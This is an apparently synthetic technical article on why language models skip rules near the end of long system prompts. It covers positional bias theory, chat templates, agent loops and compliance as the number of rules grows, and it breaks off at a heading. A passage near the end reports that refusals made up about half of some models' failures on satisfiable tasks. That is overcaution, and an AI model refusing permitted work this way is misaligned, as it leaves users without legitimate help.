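# When and why language models skip instructions placed late in long system prompts

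## Where a system prompt sits in the model's input

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation in a language model's input. The model is a general program that continues the text it is given. The system prompt can turn it into a complaints assistant for one airline, for example, by setting the tone, listing what the assistant may and may not do, and laying out the procedures. A few sentences are enough for a simple chatbot, but an agent's system prompt often runs to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can request an action such as a database search, receive the result and continue.

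Developers of agents report that models repeatedly follow most of a long system prompt but skip something near the end, such as a scoring procedure, a tool call that should come before every answer, or a rule for handing certain requests to another agent. The rule's position could explain this, but so could the larger number of rules in a long prompt, the length of agents' conversations, or a difference in kind between the rules at the bottom and those at the top. Telling these causes apart starts with knowing where the end of the system prompt lies in the model's input.

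### Tokens, the context window and attention

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, an index into the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Bolin, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that this window includes both input and output tokens.

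Context windows have grown from about 128,000 tokens to a million, a jump that began with Google's Gemini 1.5 in 2024 (Breunig, 2026, *The State of Context Engineering*). A 12,000-token system prompt fills a little over 1% of a million-token window. So when a model with such a window skips the prompt's last rule, the rule probably wasn't cut off; it is in the input, but the model makes too little use of it.

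How much use a model makes of a piece of text depends largely on attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. To update the vector of token $i$, it computes a score $Z_{ij}$ for every token $j$ within reach, converts the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of those tokens' vectors after a learned transformation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, write the weights in a form that, for an ordinary language model, comes to

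$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(Z_{ik})}$$

The sum includes only token $i$ and the tokens before it, a restriction called the causal mask. If the sum includes three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, so increasing one token's weight reduces the combined weight of the others. No token in the sum gets a weight of exactly zero. A real model repeats this operation in many layers.

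The user's request comes after the rules in the system prompt, so the mask prevents the model from using the request when it builds its vectors for the rules. The request's tokens can still draw on the rules.

Position bias is a model's tendency to use a piece of text more or less because of the text's position rather than its content. Primacy bias favours earlier text, and recency bias favours later text. Both can arise from the attention mask combined with the way the model encodes distance between tokens.

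### How the pieces become one sequence

Although a chat interface shows separate messages, the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, as *Chat templates* explains in the documentation from Hugging Face, which publishes a widely used library for running open models. A program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a chat role that identifies its source: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. A chat template converts the list into one sequence and inserts special marker tokens at the boundaries. The markers differ between models, even between two fine-tuned from the same base model, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. For many models, the template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model begins writing after it.

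A message's role indicates its priority as well as its source. According to Bolin, OpenAI's system gives the highest priority to system messages, followed by developer, user, and assistant messages. By design, a developer's rule outranks a user's request regardless of where each appears in the input, but the model receives that priority only as more tokens in the same sequence.

For each tool that an agent may call, the developer supplies a definition with a name, a description and a list of parameters. These definitions are also text in the input, and they come before or after the developer's own instructions, depending on the provider.

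Anthropic's *Define tools* shows that the template for Claude models starts with formatting instructions, followed by the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt, and a block of tool configuration. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* gives the same general order, with tools first, then the system prompt, then messages. According to Bolin, OpenAI's hosted service also puts tools before instructions. Its server writes its own system message, then adds the tool definitions, the model's instructions, and the rest of the input.

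The open-weight gpt-oss models use the opposite order. In OpenAI's published format, the developer message starts with the developer's instructions, and the tool definitions follow. With a large set of tools, thousands of tokens of parameter lists may separate a rule at the end of those instructions from the user's first word. On Claude, some tool definitions can also come well after the system prompt. When the model finds an extra tool through a search, Anthropic's interface adds that tool's definition inside the conversation.

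### The agent loop

To use a tool, a model writes out the call, and the surrounding program executes it, adds the call and its result to the history, and runs the model again. Hugging Face's *Tool use* walks through this sequence. The model retains nothing between requests, so the program has to send everything each time. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as re-sending the full context, including the system prompt, with every new message.

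Bolin notes that one user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and every result lengthens the input. Codex keeps the old input as an exact prefix of the new one so that the provider can reuse computation it has already done. This reuse, called prompt caching, gives developers a reason to put stable instructions first and add everything else after them. When the input grows too long, Codex performs compaction, replacing the older conversation with a shorter stand-in such as a summary. When someone changes the agent's permissions mid-session, Codex leaves the original message unchanged and adds a new developer message later in the input.

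### Three things that "late" can mean

Suppose the airline's assistant has a system prompt of 12,000 tokens, and the last 600 contain three rules. One is a rating protocol (a prescribed scoring procedure), under which the assistant must grade each complaint for severity, cost and urgency, in that order, on a scale of 1 to 5. Another is a mandatory tool call (a call the instructions require before or after some other action), and here the assistant must look up the customer's record before any reply. The third is a routing instruction (a rule for who handles a given kind of request), which sends threats of legal action to a human. The table follows these 600 tokens through a session, assuming that nothing precedes the system prompt.

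| Moment | Input length (tokens) | Place of the three rules | Tokens from the last rule to the point of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a 200-token user message | 12,200 | 93–98% of the way through | 200 |
| The same, with 5,000 tokens of tool definitions after the system prompt | 17,200 | 66–70% | 5,200 |
| After 60,000 more tokens of history, without those definitions | 72,200 | 16–17% | 60,200 |
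| After compaction of that history to 3,000 tokens | 15,200 | 75–79% | 3,200 |

The developer has not changed the rules, but they have moved from the end of the input to its first fifth, then most of the way back to the end. They are always late in the system prompt, because they are far down a list of rules and follow 11,400 tokens of other instructions. If "late" means far from the point where the model is writing, they are late only once the history has grown. "Late" can also describe an instruction that arrives in a later message, such as Codex's new permissions or a customer's request at the fortieth exchange to continue in French. Such an instruction starts out close to the point of writing, and the rules are never late in this sense. From here on, "late instruction" means one near the end of the system prompt, whatever follows it.

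The last rule in a system prompt is always closer than the first to the point where the model starts writing. In the 72,200-token input, the system prompt begins 72,200 tokens before that point and ends 60,200 tokens before it. A bias towards recent text would weaken the effect of the whole system prompt in a long session, and of its opening most of all. So if a model follows the first rules and skips the last ones, distance alone cannot be the reason. The cause could be primacy (a bias towards the earliest text), poorer use of text in the middle, or something unrelated to position.

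### The "lost in the middle" experiment

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did much to popularize the idea that position in the input matters. The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and whose answers appear in a paragraph of Wikipedia. For each question, they gave the model 10, 20 or 30 short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others came from a search system and were related to the question but didn't answer it. The researchers then varied the position of the passage with the answer, while keeping the question at the end of the input. They counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

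The table below shows the share of correct responses with 20 passages. The last column gives the score when the model answered from memory, without any passages.

| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |
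| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The paper became famous for its GPT-3.5-Turbo results. When the answer was in the tenth passage, the model scored slightly lower than it did with no passages at all. Its scores formed a U, high when the answer was near the start or end and low in between, a pattern now called "lost in the middle". The U was less pronounced for the other models. Claude-1.3's scores varied by about four points across all positions, and LongChat-13B did much better when the answer was near the start but barely recovered when it was at the end.

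Liu and colleagues also tested whether the U-shaped pattern came from instruction fine-tuning, since the examples used in that training commonly put the instruction at the start. The pattern also appeared in MPT-30B, the version of the model without this training. It varied with model size, as Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters favoured only recent text, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion favoured both ends.

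In a second task, the researchers gave the model up to 300 pairs of random, meaningless codes and asked it to return the partner of one code. Claude-1.3 was close to perfect, while the long-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in a list of 300. When the researchers put the requested code before the list as well as after it, the same model got every item right. Doing the same in question answering changed little. A system prompt has the less favourable order, with the rules first and the request afterwards, though it's unclear how far a result about matching codes applies to rules in plain language.

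These models dated from 2023, and the 20-passage inputs were roughly 3,000 tokens long. *HELMET* (2024), a later evaluation of long-context models, placed a target fact at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end. Some, including Llama-3, still did somewhat better when it was near the beginning, but in long inputs performance was often better with the fact in the middle than at the start, so the U-shaped curve is only one of several patterns.

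### Why finding a fact is different from obeying a rule

The 2023 curve, if applied directly to the airline's assistant, does not predict the failure that developers describe, at least not at the start of a session. After the first user message, the three rules lie 93 to 98% of the way through the input, where the U is high again, so the rules in the middle of the prompt should suffer instead. After 60,000 tokens of history, the three rules lie at 16 to 17%. The closest position in the experiment is the fifth passage of 20, where GPT-3.5-Turbo had already lost nearly all of the advantage it had at the start of the input. The curve would therefore predict trouble in long sessions if a result from 3,000 tokens holds at 72,000. The *HELMET* results give little reason to expect that, and if models generally favor recent text, the last rules should do better than the first ones.

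A deeper problem with applying the 2023 experiment to system prompts is that the task differs. In the experiment, the question came right before the model's answer and described what to look for. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, calls an instruction in such a file "an always-on rule, not a query answer". The model has to apply a rule like this even when nothing in the user's message resembles it. For example, a customer who complains about a lost suitcase does not mention severity scores or record lookups, but the model still has to follow the rules about them.

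The model could safely ignore the other 19 passages in the question-answering test because they were distractors, whereas the other 11,400 tokens of a system prompt are mostly instructions that apply at the same time. The test also required only one short answer, while a mandatory tool call has to be repeated before each reply, even hours into a session. The scores mean different things as well, because GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer 56.1% of the questions from memory without seeing any passages, but no model can guess an airline's private rating protocol.

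## How the transformer architecture favours some positions

A transformer's design gives some positions in the input more influence than others, even before training and regardless of what the text says. An input token's influence is how much the model's prediction of the next token changes when its vector changes slightly. Causal masking gives more influence to tokens near the start of the input, while residual connections and the common positional encodings give more to tokens near the end. Several researchers have worked out the combined effect mathematically and compared it with measurements on real models.

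### The parts and their pull

The causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, favours the start of the input, and does so more strongly in deeper models. The advantage is small in a single layer, but large models have dozens of layers, and information from an early token can also reach the end of the input through the tokens in between. With four tokens and two layers, for example, token 1 can reach token 4 directly in either layer or pass through token 2 or token 3, which makes four routes. Token 3 has two routes, and token 4 has only one, staying in place through both layers. Each added layer increases the number of routes from early tokens faster than the number from late ones.

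A residual connection adds a layer's output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing the vector. The final vector is therefore the original one plus the sum of everything the layers added (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so residual connections preserve the last token's own contribution and favour the end of the input.

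Positional encoding gives the model information about token order or distance. The model scores token $j$ for token $i$ by comparing a query vector computed from $i$ with a key vector computed from $j$, and the score is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts $m(i-j)$ from this score, where $m$ is a fixed slope. With a slope of 0.1, a token 11 places back gets about 37% of the attention weight of an otherwise equal token one place back.

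RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so its effect on the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. If a query and a key start out pointing the same way, the angle between them grows with distance and the score falls. Wu and colleagues show that this decline is much weaker than ALiBi's when a model relies on the components that rotate slowly, as trained models mostly seem to. At a typical 1/10,000 of a radian per token, a distance of 1,000 tokens turns the vectors apart by only 0.1 radians, which lowers the cosine of the angle between them from 1 to 0.995.

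Some recent models depart from this design. Kimi K3, which has a million-token window, uses no positional encoding, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026). In 69 of its 93 layers, a fixed-size running summary replaces ordinary attention, and older content gradually fades from that summary, which conveys the order. The theories below concern ordinary attention, so they may not apply to such a model.

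### Following influence through the layers

To combine these effects, researchers treat each layer as a mixture of keeping a token's vector and averaging it with others. For layer $t$,

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

Here $A^{(t)}$ is the matrix of attention weights, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The number $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of attention relative to the residual connection. If $\lambda_t$ is 0.2, a token's new vector is 80% its old vector and 20% a weighted average of the vectors of the tokens it can attend to.

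Multiplying these matrices over all $T$ layers gives

$$P = R^{(T)} R^{(T-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of token $i$'s final vector that traces back to input token $j$. In an input of $n$ tokens, the model predicts the next token from position $n$, so the last row is the one that matters for the output. Its entries add up to 1, so each entry is one position's share of the total influence.

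Abnar and Zuidema introduced this calculation, known as attention rollout, in 2020, with $\lambda$ fixed at one half. It ignores the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process every token separately. It tracks how much information can flow from each position, but not how that information affects the prediction.

### With attention alone, the first token takes over

Suppose first that there are no residual connections, so that $\lambda$ is 1 in every layer, and that each token spreads its attention evenly over everything the mask allows. With ten tokens and one layer, each position has a 0.1 share of the influence on the last token. After two layers, the first position's share is 0.293 and the last position's is 0.010. The first position's share rises to 0.506 after three layers and 0.99 after ten. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so influence traced back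 to it stays there, while each further layer moves part of any later token's share to earlier tokens.

Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share still approaches 1 as the number of layers grows without limit when attention is not spread evenly across tokens. This holds provided that the model's weights stay within certain bounds. The share of a later token $j$ shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$, where $t$ is the number of layers and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The proof relies on attention weights never being exactly zero, so no text can completely block the first token's influence. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this convergence but doesn't stop it.

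With a limited number of layers, ALiBi counteracts this pull. Wu and colleagues find that with $t$ layers and an ALiBi slope of $m$, influence peaks roughly $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens before the current position. For 32 layers and a slope of 0.05, that is about 620 tokens back. The peak moves closer with a steeper slope and further back with more layers.

The same study also trained small attention-only networks to find the right label among eight labelled items. Even when the answer was equally likely to be at any position during training, the networks did better when it came early, and this preference was stronger in deeper networks. RoPE reduced the preference somewhat, and an ALiBi-style penalty reduced it more.

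The collapse can't occur in working language models, because a model whose output depended only on the first token couldn't answer anything. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch between their result and real models and left it as an open problem. Their proof covers attention but not residual connections.

### Residual connections restore recency

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) puts the residual connections back and estimates $\lambda$ separately for each layer of a trained model. The estimate compares the length of a layer's attention output with the lengths of the vectors before and after the output is added. For example, if an output of length 1 points in the same direction as an existing vector of length 10, $\lambda$ is 1/11, or about 0.09.

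The proofs assume that, on balance, later tokens draw on later text than earlier tokens do, which was very nearly true of the models examined. Under that assumption, each added layer of masked attention moves influence towards the start. A smaller $\lambda$ or any positional encoding that favours nearby tokens moves it towards the end.

The researchers then tested the calculation on ten models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, and three collections of text, for a total of 30 settings. The inputs were 256 tokens long. For the ALiBi models, they removed everything that depended on the text from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and the slopes. They couldn't do this for RoPE, which rotates vectors that come from the text, so they averaged the attention contributions over many texts instead.

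To measure influence in the real models, they calculated how strongly the probability of the predicted token responded to a small change in each input vector. They then compared this profile with the rollout by calculating how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the input's length. With attention alone, the mean distance was 0.62. Fixing $\lambda$ at one half reduced it only to 0.60, while estimating $\lambda$ for each layer reduced it to 0.09. Many of the measured profiles were U-shaped.

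The result also held when the researchers measured influence by blanking out one token at a time, with a mean distance of 0.10. On Wikipedia inputs of 2,048 tokens, the distances ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. For two of the smaller ALiBi models, however, a fixed $\lambda$ of one half did almost as well.

A match between two curves could be a coincidence, so an experiment that altered the models is more persuasive. It multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. The rollout correctly predicted whether early and recent tokens would gain or lose influence in all 24 comparisons, though four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Most changes were also smaller than predicted. The balance between attention and residual connections therefore seems to help cause the profile.

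### The U-shape before training

The values of $\lambda$ in that work came from trained models, so they don't show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture and how much from training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from random weights. In an untrained network, queries and keys have no systematic relation, so all the attention scores are close to zero and attention is almost even, with token $i$ giving a weight of about $1/i$ to itself and to each token before it.

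If $M$ is the matrix of these even weights and $\alpha$ is a constant mixing weight, each layer applies $N = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha M$. The influence profile after $H$ layers is the last row of $N^H$. For two layers and a mixing weight of 0.5,

$$N^2 = 0.25\,I + 0.5\,M + 0.25\,M^2$$

The first term covers information that bypasses attention in both layers, the middle term covers information that goes through attention once, and the last term covers information that goes through it twice. With ten positions, every entry in the last row of $M$ is 0.1. In the last row of $M^2$, the entry at position $j$ is $\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{j}+\frac{1}{j+1}+\cdots+\frac{1}{10}\right)$, which falls from 0.293 at position 1 to 0.01 at position 10.

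Position 1 therefore has an influence of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.293 = 0.123. For position 10, the same two terms are 0.05 and 0.0025, and the path that bypasses attention adds 0.25, for a total of 0.303. The table gives the whole row, with the attention-only case for comparison.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
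| With residual connections | 0.123 | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.303 |

With residual connections, influence falls steadily from the first position to the ninth and then jumps at the last, so the low point is just before the end, not in the middle. In a chat, the final token typically belongs to the markers after the user's message. If real models behaved like this, the last rule of a system prompt would be in nearly the worst place at the start of a session.

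This is a toy case, however, and the pattern of influence depends on the number of layers. With ten layers and the same mixing weight, position 1 has an influence of 0.76 and position 10 only 0.003, so the jump at the end has almost vanished. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that any constant mixing weight above zero leads to collapse onto the first token if the network is deep enough.

Chowdhury checked the theory on an untrained Qwen2 network with 24 layers and inputs of 2,048 tokens. The measured influence was U-shaped, and its ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the theory's. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because RoPE rotates vectors, and a randomly oriented vector is still randomly oriented after a rotation. RoPE therefore gives an untrained network no systematic preference for nearby tokens. This is compatible with the decay that Wu and colleagues derived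 for RoPE, which assumes that queries and keys already point in similar directions, as they can after training. Untrained GPT-2 networks, which use a different positional encoding, also had the U-shape.

The trained version of the same Qwen2 model kept the U shape, but its highest influence was about 1,000 times its lowest, compared with 100 times before training. Training also spread the recency peak over the final 10 to 15% of the tokens. If that proportion held for the airline assistant's 12,200-token input, the peak would cover at least the last 1,220 tokens, including the three late rules. Like the 2023 question-answering curve, this would favour those rules over the ones in the middle of the prompt until a long conversation history pushed them out of the peak. However, the proportion comes from one model with half a billion parameters, so it isn't a reliable guide to inputs of that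 length.

### How firm the theory is

In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) analyse a model related to Chowdhury's, in which depth is continuous. They conclude that masking can amplify the influence of early positions and residual connections can preserve a bias towards the end, but neither is enough to force a U-shape. Chowdhury therefore goes too far in calling the U-shape "a structural inevitability" of deep transformers.

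Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens. The third token puts 98% of its attention on the second, and the second puts 99% on itself. In a continuous version of the rollout with moderate mixing, the three positions have influences of about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, so the middle dominates. The attention weights override the usual effect of the mask and the residual connections. A trained model could in principle favour a rule in the middle of a prompt in the same way.

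Measurements inside trained models pose another challenge. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) object that attention weights don't show how much a position contributes to the prediction. They instead used gradients to estimate each position's contribution in each layer of four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. They slid a ten-word window along eight texts so that every word took every position.

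The last fifth of the positions accounted for roughly 30 to 40% of the importance in early layers and nearly all of it in the final layer. The first positions had a small advantage that shrank in deeper layers. Shuffling the words hardly changed this pattern, so it comes from position rather than meaning.

This need not contradict the theory that depth favours early text, because the two approaches measure different things. Rollout traces the final vector back to the original input. Rahimi and colleagues measured how much the vector at each position matters once it has reached a given layer, and by then information from early text may already have moved into later vectors. In the final layer, only the last vector feeds the prediction, so it holds all the importance. Their windows were also very short, and when they extended them to 50 words, importance dipped more in the middle, as the theories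 would suggest.

### Attention sinks

Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In trained models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often only a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that Llama 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the start marker in a typical prompt.

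Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to place its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, which acts as an attention sink. The vector the head takes from the start marker is very small, so the head then has almost no effect.

The sink also limits how far information spreads between tokens. Replacing one word in the input, such as "greatest" with "best", changed the vectors of other tokens much more when the researchers had removed the start marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) attributes the sink to the first token's keys, which act like a constant added to that token's attention score.

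A heavy attention weight on the first token therefore doesn't show that the model uses the first rule well. That token may be a marker that comes before the system prompt, and the attention head may add almost nothing from it to its output. Sun and colleagues found that attention sinks even bias some heads towards nearby text, and that suppressing the sinks did not harm language modelling.

Researchers disagree about how sinks relate to the collapse described in the theory. Wu and colleagues link the two because the mask makes the first token a source for every other token, and Chowdhury calls masking the true origin of sinks. Rizwan and colleagues found evidence that training plays a larger role. In a model with about a million parameters, they removed almost all of the sink by changing the training objective without changing the architecture. The size of the sink and the strength of the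 position bias also varied independently across their models.

Those models may be too small to give a conclusive result. Adding a gate to attention had cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters, but it had no such effect in the smaller models.

### Position bias as a product of training

A rival account attributes the preference for some positions to what models have to retrieve during training. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 and Llama networks from scratch on lists of 64 items, using tasks from research on human memory. In one task, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order, and in another, only the last one to seven items.

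The models that learned to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, and those that learned to recall recent items did best near the end. GPT-2 networks trained on both tasks together had a U-shaped accuracy curve, higher at both ends of the list than in the middle. The Llama network, larger than GPT-2 Small, recalled nearly everything but tended to begin from either end of the list. On this account, the U-shape is a reasonable adaptation to needing sometimes any part of the text and sometimes the latest part.

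The experiments don't rule out a role for architecture. After the same whole-list training, a recurrent network that processes its input strictly in order favoured the start of the list, but T5, whose encoder attends both forwards and backwards, did not. Disrupting the attention layers that contained strong sinks removed the advantage at the start in models trained on the whole-list task and barely affected models trained on recent items. Since the disruption also reduced recall across the rest of the list, it may have damaged more than the sink.

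Wu and colleagues found a similar mixture of causes in their small networks. Networks with positional encoding developed a U-shape when the answer in the training data was always in the first or last position, but not when it was equally likely to be anywhere. A network with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned the bias towards the first position but not the one towards the last, so the architecture limited which biases the network could learn from the data.

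The architecture seems to create an initial bias towards some positions, which training can strengthen, spread out or largely overcome. The models trained on the whole-list task alone recalled items from every position almost perfectly, even though they had causal masks and residual connections. It's harder to say what ordinary training does, because web pages and conversations are much more varied than lists of nouns. The U-shape that Chowdhury measured in the trained Qwen2 model shows only that ordinary training didn't remove the bias in that case.

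### Smaller U-shapes inside segments

Training also makes models sensitive to boundaries within the input. Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, with no separators, and measured influence again. In the trained Qwen2 model, influence rose sharply at the joins, and Chowdhury describes the stretch between two joins as a smaller U-shape. In a separate 100-step training run of a fresh network, sharp spikes appeared within about 50 steps.

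At least the spikes must come from training, because the untrained network had the same mask and residual connections, and its curve ran smoothly through the joins. This counts against Chowdhury's explanation of the smaller U-shapes, which is that the architecture repeats the same pattern at every scale between boundary tokens.

A long system prompt usually has headings, lists and tagged blocks. If these act like boundaries between documents, a rule's position within its own section could matter as well as its position in the whole prompt. The first line under a heading near the end might then have more influence than the fifth line under a heading near the start. Chowdhury includes formatting delimiters and segment markers among the possible boundaries, but the experiment used only boundaries between documents.

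### From influence to following a rule

None of these theories predicts how often a model will follow a rule at a given position. Chowdhury explicitly does not treat the gradient measure as retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task performance to future work.

These researchers measure the size of an influence but not its direction. If a rule against offering refunds made the assistant more likely to mention a refund, the rule would still count as influential. The measurements are also averages over ordinary text, where the next token could be anything. The airline's mandatory record lookup matters most at the token where the model begins either a tool call or a reply to the customer, and a rule can determine that token even if it has little influence on the average one.

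Shares of influence are also misleading because the system prompt's combined share can fall without a proportional fall in the assistant's compliance. The shares always add up to 1, so 60,000 tokens of conversation will reduce the system prompt's share if they have any influence at all. But a small share may still be enough to change which of two tokens the model chooses.

A large share doesn't guarantee compliance either. Suppose the assistant grades a complaint for cost, then severity, then urgency, on the prescribed scale of 1 to 5. The rating protocol plainly influenced the answer, which uses its criteria and scale, but the assistant still broke the rule about the order of the criteria.

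## How the number of instructions affects which are dropped

A model can skip rules in a long system prompt even if their position has no effect. Each added rule is another chance to fail, so a model that rarely breaks any particular rule can still break at least one in most of its answers.

Suppose 80 rules in the airline's system prompt apply to every answer, and the assistant follows each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it follows all $k$ rules is

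$$P(\text{all } k) = p^k$$

If a model follows each rule independently with probability $p$, its chance of following all 80 rules is 45% when $p$ is 0.99 and 20% when $p$ is 0.98. In the second case, it breaks an average of 1.6 rules per answer.

Under this formula, the last rule fails no more often than the first, but a developer could easily think otherwise. A missing record lookup is easier to spot in the logs than a slightly wrong tone. Also, if the developer has been adding rules at the end, the assistant has had to follow the newest rules only in a long prompt, whereas it also followed the oldest ones when the prompt was short.

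The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same as the list grows and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Experiments show that $p$ falls, often steeply, but that most failures are only weakly linked.

### Reliability falls as the list grows

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on writing tasks with up to ten rules and programming tasks with up to six. They kept the task the same while adding rules, chose rules that didn't conflict, and used a program to check whether the models followed each one.

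For six of the models, they then predicted how often an answer would follow every rule by multiplying the rates at which the model followed each one. Their predictions for ten-rule writing tasks were off by an average of 34 percentage points when they measured each rule on its own, but by only 2 points when they measured each rule alongside nine others. Multiplying the rates therefore works well only when they are measured in a list of the same length.

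One programming rule limited the number of characters per line. When this was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other rules present, those rates fell to 20% and 2%. The models' code still passed its functional tests about as often as before, so a user who only ran the code would not have noticed the broken rule.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better than comparable models without this training. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning went through the rules one by one.

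### How independent the failures are

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports the most direct test of independence. It gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules drawn from 36 types, such as an exact word count, a forbidden letter, or sentences in alphabetical order. One program rejected combinations of rules that no text could satisfy, and others checked whether each response followed each rule.

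The average compliance rate closely followed $72.0\% \times 0.922^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the number of rules, so each added rule reduced it to 92.2% of its previous level. With eight rules, the models followed about 41% of the individual rules, but only 5.7% of answers satisfied all eight. Even for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, fewer than half of the answers were fully compliant once there were seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer. Many of these rules are much more awkward than those in a typical agent's prompt, so the thresholds don't apply directly to such prompts.

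Vasileva measured how failures were linked by calculating the coefficient $\varphi$ for each pair of rules. It is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. The mean was 0.067, and just over half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. In most of the pairs with high values, both rules depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a sentence-count rule and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a given word.

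Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. That fairly describes most pairs, but $p^k$ still underestimates full compliance here. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, while the observed rate was 5.7%. Part of the gap comes from averaging strong and weak models together, but applying the formula to each model separately and averaging the results still gives only about 1.5%. The formula also underestimates full compliance for GPT-5.5 alone. With six rules, GPT-5.5 followed each rule 85.8% of the time on average, which predicts 40% fully compliant answers, but at least half were fully compliant.

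Failures must therefore cluster in some answers, leaving others with fewer. Refusals are a likely cause, because a refusal can break many rules at once. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable tasks were refusals. Some other models used up their output limit on reasoning before answering. The published $\varphi$ values are medians across models, so all-or-nothing failures that are common in only a few models would barely affect them. When failures cluster, $p^k$ underestimates the share of perfect answers.

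Failures also tend to recur when the same model tries the same task again. Vasileva let three models make five attempts at each task and counted the task as a success if any attempt satisfied every rule. The extra attempts raised the success rate by only about two-fifths as much as independent attempts would have. These repeated failures occurred in a test where position hardly mattered, so when an assistant skips the same rule each time a developer reruns a request, that doesn't necessarily mean the rule's position is the cause.

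Vasileva shuffled the rules in each task to check whether their position affected which ones were dropped. The correlation between a rule's place in the list and its chance of success had an average strength of just 0.029. Its direction changed with the number of rules, so the models did not consistently favour the first or last rules. This is good evidence that models can drop many rules without a position bias, at least in lists of up to 12.

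The kind of rule mattered far more. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and 87% of the time with eight or more rules. Compliance with a rule that every sentence must begin with the last word of the previous one fell by more than half once there were four rules. Relative to starting rates, compliance with rules about structure and order fell about twice as fast as compliance with rules about particular words or letters. Vasileva attributes this to the need to keep track of some rules throughout the answer. If a system prompt has simple prohibitions at the top and multi-step procedures at the bottom, a model could therefore drop more rules from the bottom because of their kind rather than their position.

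### Lists of up to 500 keywords

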